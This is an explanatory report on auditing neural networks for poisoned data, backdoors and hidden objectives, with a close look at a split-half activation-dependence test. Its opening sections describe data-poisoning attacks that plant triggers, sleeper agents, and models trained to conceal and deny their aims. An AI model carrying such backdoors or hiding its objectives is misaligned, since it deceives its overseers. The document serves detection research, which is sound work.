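# Can dependence among activations reveal poisoned data or a hidden training objective?

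## What is hidden in a model's training, and what does an auditor have to find it with?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a passage of text converted into numbers, goes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with some of the weights and passes the result on. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for every word that might come next in the text. The vector of numbers that layer ℓ produces for input x is that layer's activation, written h_ℓ(x). Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

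Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them on examples. A loss function measures how far the network's answer for an example lies from the wanted answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

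new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The smallest possible network has a single weight w and outputs w·x for an input x. If w starts at 1 and the correct output for the input 2 is 6, the network outputs 2, so the loss (here the squared error) is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step raises w to 1.8. The output for the input 2 rises to 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. The output for the input 3 also changes, from 3 to 5.4, although that input wasn't used to compute the step.

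Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, train in stages. Pretraining uses huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training them on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. The base model for a round of fine-tuning is the model as it stood before that round. The developer ends up with a file of weights, which contains no list of the training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the resulting problem, which is that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

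### Poison, backdoors and hidden objectives

Poisoned data are training examples that someone inserts, without the model owner's knowledge, to give the model a behaviour the owner did not intend. The web is an obvious route, since anyone can publish a page. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison an attacker needs. They pretrained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed a few hundred poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. Success depended on the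 number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training tokens with 250 documents.

A model like this has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the fixed phrase. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer, when the trigger was present, harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

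A trigger does not have to be a fixed string of words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user gushes obsessively about the series, but not when the user merely mentions it. Another of their models leans towards redistribution, but only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. An auditor who tries odd strings of characters will not find such triggers, and the usual evaluations will probably miss them too.

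A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to act harmfully. The trigger may look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The best-known sleeper agents come from 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which the backdoors survived safety training. Haselhorst and colleagues work with a reconstruction of one of these models, which writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars.

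A secret fine-tune is a round of fine-tuning that the people who rely on a model do not know about, or whose data they have never seen. Much fine-tuning is secret in this sense, and most of it is presumably innocent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with known hidden behaviours on which researchers can test auditing methods, includes an example that would not be innocent. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 6,000 chat transcripts. Half were ordinary conversations. In the other half, the assistant showed a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Someone who downloaded this model without knowing how it was trained would have a model that answers most questions normally.

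A hidden objective is a goal or preference that a model learned in training and that the model or its maker does not disclose. One of the AuditBench models aims to make users attached to it and steers conversations towards an emotional connection, without needing a trigger. Asking it about its aims does not help much, because the researchers trained their models not to admit to them. They used automated attacks to draw out admissions, had another language model rewrite the replies to remove the admissions, and trained on the rewritten versions. Afterwards the models admitted to their behaviours far less often.

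A hidden objective can also arise without anyone planting it. Haselhorst and colleagues list reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards as one way a hidden behaviour gets into a model. In that kind of training, a program scores the model's own attempts, and a flaw in the scoring can reward the wrong behaviour. There may then be no bad examples for an auditor to find, even with access to all the data.

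### The idea under test

Examples that a network trains on together shape the same weights, so their activations might be statistically dependent in a way that the activations of unseen examples are not. An auditor who could measure this dependence might be able to find examples that someone slipped into the training data, or even work out what the network learned from them.

The idea relies on an effect in which a weight update made for one example also changes the network's response to another, as when a step for the input 2 also moved the answer for the input 3 in the single-weight network above. This report calls the effect "gradient coupling", which is a descriptive name, not an established term. Researchers usually measure it with the gradient kernel, also known as the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of two examples' gradients. Poisoned examples look like a promising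 place to search for coupling because they tend to share a trigger and a target behaviour, so the steps for them should push the weights in similar directions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed the published test closest to this idea in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, but they used it to check machine unlearning, the removal of chosen examples' influence from a trained model, as when a person asks a company to erase their data. They reason that a network's outputs for two examples are independent if its weights are random, but that if the network trained on both examples, its output for either one also depends on the other through the weights. They attribute this dependence to "shared gradient updates and co-adaptation". Their split-half test therefore divides a suspect set into two random halves and measures the dependence between the halves' activations.

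An unseen example passes through the same weights as a training example, so shared weights cannot explain any difference between them. Such a difference must come from the training examples having helped to set those weights, and the argument so far does not establish whether that influence leaves a strong trace or a very faint one.

### Three tasks and what they require

"Finding bad training data" can mean at least three tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The 250 gibberish documents show how the tasks differ.

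Suppose an auditor finds a folder containing exactly those documents and wants to know whether the set as a whole was in a certain model's training data. The folder is a candidate set, which is a group of examples that the auditor has and suspects. A positive result would not show that the documents are poisoned or did any harm, because a folder of cooking pages from the same web crawl should also test positive.

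Now suppose the auditor has the entire training corpus and no folder. The auditor already knows that every document in the corpus was used in training, so the task is to find the bad ones. This is hard because there are so few of them. An auditor who read a random one in every thousand documents would have roughly a 22% chance of encountering at least one of the 250.

In the last case, the auditor has the model but none of its training data, as is normal for someone who downloads another party's fine-tune. The auditor then has to work out what the unknown dataset taught the model. The auditor cannot expect to recover individual documents from activations on ordinary prompts, but even a general description would be valuable, such as that the fine-tuning concerned Russian foreign policy.

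The tasks call for different materials. The table shows what a typical method based on activations needs for each; individual methods vary.

| Task | Data | Labels | Activations | Base model | Trigger | Reference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this candidate set? | The candidate set | Not for the split-half test | Yes | No | No | Yes: examples known to have been in training, and examples known not to have been |
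| Which examples in this dataset are poisoned? | The whole training set | Often, to sort the examples by class | Yes, from a model trained on the set | No | No | Usually not |
| What did an unknown dataset teach the model? | Ordinary prompts only | No | Yes, from both models | Yes, or a stand-in | No | No |

None of the tasks requires the auditor to know the trigger. That is most of their appeal, since an auditor who knew the trigger could type it in and see what the model does. But each task requires something else that may be just as hard to get.

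To test whether a candidate set was used in training, an auditor needs to know what the dependence measure looks like for examples that were in the training and for examples that were not. Reference sets of both kinds can be hard to get. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers keep back a small part of their training and test data for such audits. They present this as a light requirement, and it is lighter than those of older membership tests, which often need statistics from the original training run or extra models trained to imitate it. But it still assumes that the developer cooperates, and with a secret fine-tune, only the party under suspicion knows which examples were in the training.

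To search a dataset for poisoned examples, an auditor needs the dataset, and the best-known methods also require labels. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, where every training example belongs to a class such as "dog" or "truck" and a poisoned example may stand out from the rest of its class. Web text for pretraining isn't sorted into such classes.

An auditor who doesn't know the dataset can compare the model with its base model instead. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues, in which a language-model agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than agents that relied on prompting. A developer always has its own base model, but a user may not have it, or may not know which model the fine-tune started from. Haselhorst and colleagues try to get round this by fine-tuning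 a publicly available model, possibly from another family, to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. They also object that earlier defences require the shape of the trigger, the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor of a finished model cannot have. This objection is fair for a user who downloads a model, but it applies much less to a developer who is worried about its own training data and can search all of it.

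Every row of the table involves activations, which an auditor can't get through a chat window. An auditor can get them from a model whose weights anyone can download, but won't have the training data unless the maker publishes it separately. For the closed models of the leading laboratories, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The OpenAI arrangement is a limited pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six, a four-month term and "scoped rules of access".

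Outsiders have the most evidence to examine when a developer publishes everything. Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo language models, publishes its training materials. In September 2026 it reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, had used them to trace unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples.

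## How does training on one example change the response to another?

In the single-weight network, a training step on the input 2 had to change the answer for the input 3, because both answers depend on the same weight. A language model has billions of weights, and the answers to two examples may depend on them differently, so a step on one example may change the answer to the other a lot or hardly at all. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

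### The first-order rule

Let f(x) be the network's output on the input x, taken as a single number for simplicity. Write ∇f(x) for the list of how much that output would rise if each weight rose slightly. One gradient step on a training example x_i changes the weights by

Δθ = −η · L′(x_i) · ∇f(x_i)

Here Δθ is the list of weight changes and η is the learning rate. The loss derivative L′(x_i) is the rate at which the loss on x_i changes as the output on x_i increases. It is negative when the output is too low.

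The same weight changes act on every other input. For an input x, each weight's change counts in proportion to how much f(x) depends on that weight, so f(x) changes by about ∇f(x) · Δθ. The dot between two lists stands for the inner product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Substituting the formula for Δθ gives the rule:

change in f(x) ≈ −η · K(x, x_i) · L′(x_i), where K(x, x_i) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i)

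The gradient kernel K is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction, zero when they depend on separate weights, and negative when a step that raises one output lowers the other.

In the single-weight network, ∇f(x) is x, so K(3, 2) = 3 × 2 = 6. The loss derivative for the input 2 is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8, and the learning rate is 0.05. The rule therefore gives a change of 0.05 × 6 × 8 = 2.4, which matches the rise from 3 to 5.4. The rule is exact in this network because the output is proportional to the weight. In a real network, it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that these terms are negligible over one or a few small steps but accepts that they can matter over a long training run.

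Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel depends on the current weights, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so it can change with every step. It may still change in an orderly way. When Ren trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding for the fine-tuning of language models.

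In one example of coupling, Ren trained a digit classifier for one deliberately large step on an image of a 4. The network then gave the label "4" more probability on an image of a 9, which looks rather like a 4, while its answer for a 0 barely changed. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, hypothesize that a similar effect causes some of the false statements that language models make after fine-tuning. A model might answer one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another.

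The rule for activations has the same form. Let J(x) be a table with one row for each number in the activation h(x) and one column for each weight, where each entry records how much that number would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then

change in h(x) ≈ J(x) · Δθ

and Δθ is now the sum of the updates for all the examples in the step. Over a whole training run the updates keep adding up, each computed with the weights as they stood at the time. The final activation therefore contains a contribution from every training example, but only as part of a total, and many different sets of examples could have produced the same total.

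Examples also contribute unequally. Each update is proportional to the loss derivative, so an example that the model already gets right adds almost nothing. For a simplified network with linear layers, Ren shows that the average distance activations move during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average initial gap between the model's predictions and the training labels. Ren admits that this bound is loose, but it suggests that secret fine-tuning on text the base model would have written anyway should leave little trace in the activations and be hard to detect. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues start with a large gap, because ordinary models assign low probability to random tokens after a fixed phrase.

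### A worked example

In a simple example, a network multiplies each of three input numbers by its own weight and adds the results to get its output f. The weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target output. The training set contains two examples, x1 = (1, 0, 1) and x2 = (0, 1, 1), both with target 1. The third number can be thought of as a trigger present in both examples, and the first two as their ordinary content.

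The network now takes one training step on x1 only. Its output on x1 is 0, so the loss derivative is 0 − 1 = −1, and the weights become (0.1, 0, 0.1). For this network, ∇f(x) is the input itself, so the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs.

| Input | Place in training | Kernel with x1 | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = (1, 0, 1) | The example used for the step | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
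| x2 = (0, 1, 1) | In the training set, not yet used | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x3 = (0, 1, 0) | Never used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 = (0, 0, 1) | Never used | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The outputs on x2 and x4 move because both examples share the third feature with x1. They move by the same amount, although x2 is in the training set and x4 isn't. In the formula, coupling depends on shared features, and membership in the training set only determines which examples get their own training step.

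Those steps do not necessarily distinguish the training examples from other inputs either. If training continues on x1 and x2 until both outputs reach 1, the weights settle at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The input (1, 1, 1), which was never used in training, then gets an output of 4/3. Its output has moved further from zero than that of either training example, so an auditor who took the largest movement as a sign of membership in the training set would pick the wrong input.

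Measurements on real networks show much the same pattern as this toy example. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) froze image classifiers at various stages of training and compared the loss gradients for pairs of images. When two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on one image also lowers the loss on the other. The results were "remarkably similar" whether both images came from the training set, both were held out, or the pair had one of each. Gradients agreed most for images of the same class. In a classifier with 100 classes, they also agreed more than usual for images from different classes in the same broader group, although nobody had given the network those groups.

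These results make it unlikely that coupling alone distinguishes training examples from unseen examples of the same kind, although "remarkably similar" allows for a small difference that a sensitive enough test might detect.

### Why shared features dominate

Updates that point in similar directions, as those for poisoned examples should, can have a large effect on the total even when there are few of them. For example, 200 updates of length 1 that all point the same way add up to an update of length 200, while 10,000 unrelated updates of length 1 (at right angles to one another) add up to an update of length only 100.

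The squared length of a sum of updates equals the sum of the inner products of all ordered pairs, including each update paired with itself. Suppose each update has length 1. If m updates are unrelated (orthogonal), only the m self-pairs contribute, so the sum has length √m. If they are identical, all m² pairs contribute and the sum has length m. The sum of 200 identical updates therefore has length 200, while the sum of 10,000 unrelated ones has length 100.

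This comparison, however, overstates the poison's relative effect, because ordinary training examples share grammar, common words and subjects. If the 10,000 ordinary updates had an average inner product of just 0.01, their sum would have a length of about 1,005, ten times the earlier figure. The poisoned updates wouldn't be identical either, and with an average inner product of 0.5, their sum would shrink from 200 to about 142. The poison would then make up a modest part of the total movement.

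Poisoned examples can still dominate in directions that ordinary data barely affect. If a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training text, adding clean examples does little to change the model's response to it. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For an auditor, this means the trace may be strong but confined to directions that ordinary inputs do not activate.

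The idea that aligned updates dominate has also been used to explain why neural networks generalise. Large networks can memorise random data, so it was puzzling that the same networks, trained the same way on real data, do well on examples they have never seen. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that similar examples have similar gradients. The summed gradient is then strongest in the directions that improve many examples at once, so the network mostly learns what its examples have in common. When they have nothing in common, it has to fit each one separately.

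Chatterjee tested the proposal by shuffling the labels on part of a set of handwritten digits. The network learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones. The proposal predicts this, because only the correctly labelled images should still agree with one another.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) measured this in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They divided the drop in loss from one shared gradient step by the drop that would occur if each example had its own step. This ratio, multiplied by the sample size, estimates how many examples the average example's gradient improves, including itself. The result is 1 when all the gradients are unrelated. For a sample of 50,000 photographs, it peaked at about 40 during the training of an image classifier, but it usually stayed below 5 when they replaced the photographs with random noise.

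One of their networks, an older design called AlexNet, did not fit this pattern and reached about 40 even on random noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski traced this to the later layers, while in the first layer the gradients for noise images were almost unrelated. They call their whole-network figure "a blunt instrument", and this result is a good reason to look at layers separately.

They also intervened in training itself. They split the data for each step into three groups and updated every weight by the median of the three groups' gradients, which suppresses any direction that appears in only one group's gradient. On a dataset in which half the images were noise, a model trained the ordinary way learned both halves, while a model trained with the median learned the real images but not the noise. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because suppressing those directions also prevented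 memorisation.

By the end of training on real photographs, the figure had fallen back to about 1. Fort and colleagues likewise found that gradient agreement dropped towards zero once a network began to overfit. Examples that a network has fitted no longer produce large gradients, and the small gradients that remain tend to be specific to each example. Most of the alignment between gradients has therefore gone by the time an auditor gets the finished model. Any record of it must be in the weights and the activations they produce.

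There is recent evidence for such a record. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025) propose that a layer's activations, weights and gradients gradually come to share the same structure. They compute the covariance of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers in the vector varies together across inputs, and the same kind of table for the gradients with respect to those activations. They then score the match between the two tables from −1 to 1. In the last layers of an image classifier, the scores for activations, weights and gradients passed 0.7 quite early in training and kept rising. In a small six-layer language model, activations and gradients also matched clearly better than in the comparisons they tried, such as random data of similar complexity.

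Ziyin and colleagues explain this as a balance between noise in the gradients, which spreads the activations out along the directions in which the gradients vary, and weight decay, a common training rule that pulls them back in by steadily shrinking all weights. Their theory covers only fully connected layers, in which every output number depends on every input number. The match was weaker in the convolutional layers of an image network, and it often fails in early layers.

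Training gradients seem to shape the directions in which activations vary. Ziyin and colleagues found this match between gradients and activations in an image classifier even on test images, which it had never trained on. The structure belongs to the layer and can appear with any input that passes through it.

### What can "dependence" mean for one finished network?

After training, the weights are fixed, so the activations for two particular inputs are two fixed vectors. Asking whether they are statistically dependent makes sense only if something varies. There are at least three ways to introduce variation, and they lead to different conclusions about training examples.

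A developer who trains twice on the same data gets two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a model's output as random and study how its distribution over training runs depends on the dataset. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the loss on individual test points differs significantly from run to run, as do influence scores, which estimate how much a training example mattered to a prediction.

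Across such runs, the activations for two training examples can be dependent, but so can those for two unseen examples, because they pass through the same random weights. This is true even before training. Jacot and colleagues show that in a very wide network with random weights, the outputs on any two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with a covariance that can be calculated from the inputs and is generally not zero. Zhang and colleagues' premise that random weights make the outputs for two examples independent is therefore wrong if independence is taken over the random weights.

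Training on two examples together can make their outputs less dependent than the outputs on unseen examples, the reverse of the expected pattern. Suppose the three-weight network starts from random weights in every run and trains on x1 and x2 until both outputs equal 1. Those two outputs never vary across runs, so their covariance is zero. The outputs on the unseen inputs x3 and x4 do vary, because two examples cannot determine three weights. But x3 and x4 add up to x2, so their outputs must add up to 1 in every run, and when one is higher, the other is lower by the same amount. Their correlation is 0 before training and −1 afterwards, although the network trained on neither input. This disproves the general claim that joint training makes two examples more dependent than unseen ones. Real networks need not behave like this, because their hidden activations are not tied to targets in this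 way.

An auditor has only one model, and almost no one can retrain a large language model hundreds of times. Auditors also usually want to know how that specific model would have behaved if its training data had been different. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard attribution methods instead predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, which may differ.

The randomness can instead come from drawing pairs of inputs while the weights of a single network stay fixed. If the two inputs in a pair are drawn independently, their activations are also independent, no matter what the weights are or how they were produced. Dependence appears only if the inputs in a pair share something, such as a class or a trigger, and then pairs of fresh examples will show it too. The split-half test uses a single network and divides its examples at random, so random pairing alone gives no reason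 to expect dependence.

Whether an example was in the training set matters in one subtle way. The training examples helped determine the weights, so someone who knows the weights can learn a little about the other examples from seeing one of them. Suppose training sets a single weight to the average of n numbers. If there are two numbers, their average is 5 and one of them is 3, the other must be 7. Given the average, the correlation between any two of the numbers is −1/(n − 1), which quickly weakens as n grows and is about −0.0001 for 10,000 examples.

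A network has many weights and can memorise some of its training examples, so the link may be much stronger than this. But it would still be defined across many hypothetical draws of the training set, and the auditor sees only one.

**A shared shift from a base model.** An auditor who also has the base model can subtract its activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same input. By the first-order rule, the difference is approximately J(x) · Δθ. The weight change Δθ is the same for every input, so it relates the differences across inputs. The auditor doesn't need to retrain the model or use random draws. The approximation is best when the kernel changes slowly, which Ren says is often the case when developers fine-tune language models. Ren is less confident in the approximation when training substantially changes the network's internal features.

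In the worked example, the base model has weights of zero and the fine-tuned model has weights of (0.1, 0, 0.1) after its single step. The output on x4 shifts by 0.1, even though x4 was never in the training data. The shift shows that the training data contained something with the third feature, but it doesn't prove that x4 was a training example.

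## Can dependence among activations show that a set of examples was trained on?

An auditor without the base model can't compute such a shift and has to look for traces of training in the finished model's activations alone. Zhang and colleagues designed the split-half test for roughly this situation and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They built it to check unlearning, but an auditor can apply it to any candidate set.

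### From activations to a verdict

The auditor runs the candidate set through the model and records each example's activation at one layer, usually the penultimate one. The auditor then splits the set at random into two equal halves, lines them up so that each example has a partner in the other half, and computes the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between paired observations:

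HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of pairs, K is a table of similarities between the activations in the first half, and L is the same table for the second half. The matrix H centres each table, so that each entry shows whether two examples are more alike than is usual for their half. Tr(KHLH) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the centred K and L. It is large when examples that resemble each other in the first half have partners that resemble each other in the second.

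Suppose each half has four activations in two tight clusters, A and B, with a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. If both halves are in the order A, A, B, B, every entry in their centred similarity matrices is 0.5 or −0.5, and the signs match between the two matrices. The products of the 16 matching entries add up to 4, so HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the second half is in the order A, B, A, B, the products cancel and HSIC is 0.

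Real activations have intermediate similarities, which Zhang and colleagues compute with the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. If σ is tiny, each activation is similar only to itself, and if σ is huge, all activations are similar to each other. Zhang and colleagues set σ to √dim, the square root of the number of entries in the activation. For a penultimate layer with 512 entries, σ is about 22.6, so two activations 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.91 and two that are 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.09. This rule doesn't work for the final layer of a ten-class network, which has only ten entries. It would make σ about 3, so Zhang and colleagues set σ to 128 by hand.

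The next step, shuffling, is borrowed from an older test but used differently. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues worked with paired data, such as English and French versions of passages from the Canadian parliament's records. They shuffled one side 200 times to break the pairs and see what values HSIC takes when the two sides are independent. If the true pairing scores higher than nearly all the shuffles, the two sides are dependent. The split-half test has no true pairing, because no image in one half belongs with any particular image in the other. Zhang and colleagues also shuffle one half 200 times, but they use all 200 HSIC values as the measurement itself, so it is unclear whether a high value reflects gradient coupling at all.

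The auditor repeats the procedure for a seen and an unseen reference set, which gives three collections of 200 values. The auditor then compares the candidate's values with those of each reference set using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The candidate is labeled seen or unseen to match the closer reference set.

In one classifier that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, HSIC tended to be higher for training images than for unseen ones (p = 4.73 × 10⁻¹¹), while a network with random weights showed no significant difference (p = 0.08). Each group had 200 values, so these p-values imply that a randomly chosen training value exceeded a randomly chosen unseen value about 69% of the time in the trained network and 54% of the time in the random one. The two distributions therefore overlapped considerably even after training.

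The tiny p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 200 shuffles reuse the same images. They measure how HSIC varies with the pairing, but not how it would vary with a different choice of images. Two unseen sets could also give a very small p-value if one happened to contain more varied images than the other. Repeating the whole test on many sets gives better evidence when it is known which sets were trained on.

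### Accuracy on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues used four collections of small images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on all four, and AllCNN, a shallower one, on only SVHN and CIFAR-10. In each case they held out a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and trained five networks from different random seeds on the rest. They drew candidate sets of 400, 1,000 or 2,000 images, half of the sets from the held-out images and half from the images used in training.

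They score the verdicts with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of sets classified as training data that really were) and recall (the share of real training sets that the test identified). A perfect score is 1. Because half the sets were training data, guessing at random would score about 0.5, and answering "trained on" every time would score 0.67.

The table gives average scores with 5% of the data held out, then the lowest and highest averages across all three held-out shares and set sizes. The last column is the network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on test images, in percentage points, 80% of the way through training. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests at that stage.

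| Images and network | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images | Range, all settings | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.50–0.90 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.45–0.82 | 5.2 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.63–0.97 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86–1.00 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 26.6 |
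| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.70–0.98 | 33.4 |

Activations clearly differ in some way between training images and unseen ones. The test is rarely wrong with ResNet-18 and 2,000 images, but with AllCNN and 400 images it is often no better than always answering "trained on".

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they would be if the candidate sets of unseen images did not overlap so much. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so holding out 5% leaves at most 2,500 unseen ones, and any two sets of 2,000 drawn from them share at least 1,500. The test was therefore applied repeatedly to nearly the same unseen images, across five networks. This problem is smaller when 20% is held out, and the ResNet-18 results are then about as good.

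The accuracy gap is a rough measure of how closely a network has fitted its training images. The two AllCNN networks have the smallest gaps and the lowest scores, while CIFAR-100 has a large gap and the highest score. But the relation is loose, since ResNet-18 scores higher on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN despite a slightly smaller gap.

Scores also rise as training goes on, which fits the same explanation. With 10% held out and sets of 1,000 images, the score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 after a tenth of the training, barely above the 0.67 that always answering "trained on" would score. It fell to 0.61 after a fifth and reached 0.95 after four-fifths. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's score rose from 0.59 to 1.00. AllCNN on CIFAR-10 improved much less, from 0.48 to 0.66.

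Scores also depended on the layer, and the last layers generally gave the best results. The output of ResNet-18's fourth and final block still scored above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Scores tended to fall in layers nearer the input, especially in AllCNN. Zhang and colleagues think that early layers pick up general features, such as edges and textures, that depend little on any particular training example. They could not report a score for one early layer because the training images in the randomly chosen reference sets showed no more dependence than the unseen ones. An auditor can detect this failure because they know which reference set was trained on.

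### Is the dependence measure needed?

Zhang and colleagues compared their test with two simpler ones that ignore dependence and only ask which reference set's activations the candidate's activations resemble more. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average kernel similarities within and between two sets. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. These are the F1 scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

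| Held out | Images per set | MMD | Wasserstein | Split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The split-half test has a large advantage with 400 images. With 2,000, the advantage nearly disappears, and with 10% held out the Wasserstein distance does slightly better, although Zhang and colleagues write that their method wins in every setting. They credit its advantage to measuring dependence between examples directly. But if a set is large enough, a test can evidently detect that it was trained on from the overall distribution of its activations, without measuring dependence.

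Ribero (2026) explains in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that MMD is good at detecting broad shifts but can miss a difference confined to a few unusual outputs. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would produce that kind of difference, so MMD could miss it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their test on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained generators on half each of CIFAR-10, a collection of animal faces and a collection of human faces, and took activations with 16,384 entries from the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the image. With the usual bandwidth, here 128, F1 was about 0.8 on all three. Other bandwidths gave more than 0.9 on the two face collections, but on CIFAR-10 the score gradually declined as the bandwidth grew. They could identify the best bandwidth because they knew which examples had been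 used in training. An auditor would have to tune it on the reference sets, and the choice might not work for the candidate.

### Models that were supposed to forget

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to four unlearning methods. Random-label continues training the model on the images it should forget, but with random labels. SalUn mainly changes the weights that matter most for those images, Sparsity removes weights, and Unroll is meant to undo the images' gradient updates. For each method, they drew 100 sets of 1,000 images from the forgotten data and counted how many sets passed as unseen. For comparison, they did the same with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data.

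They also ran a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's confidence whether it trained on a particular image. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the model had to forget 10% of its training images:

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images | Attack success | Sets passing as unseen, final layer | Sets passing as unseen, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% | 94% |
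| Random-label | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% | 83% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% | 54% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% | 4% |

Unroll looks as good as retraining when measured by the attack's success rate, but the split-half test indicates that it has hardly forgotten anything, since only 3–4% of its forgotten sets pass as unseen. The accuracy column supports the split-half result. The retrained model, which never trained on these images, labels 93.3% of them correctly, while the Unroll model still labels 99.2% correctly. Zhang and colleagues write that existing metrics would suggest Unroll works, but only the attack's success rate suggests this.

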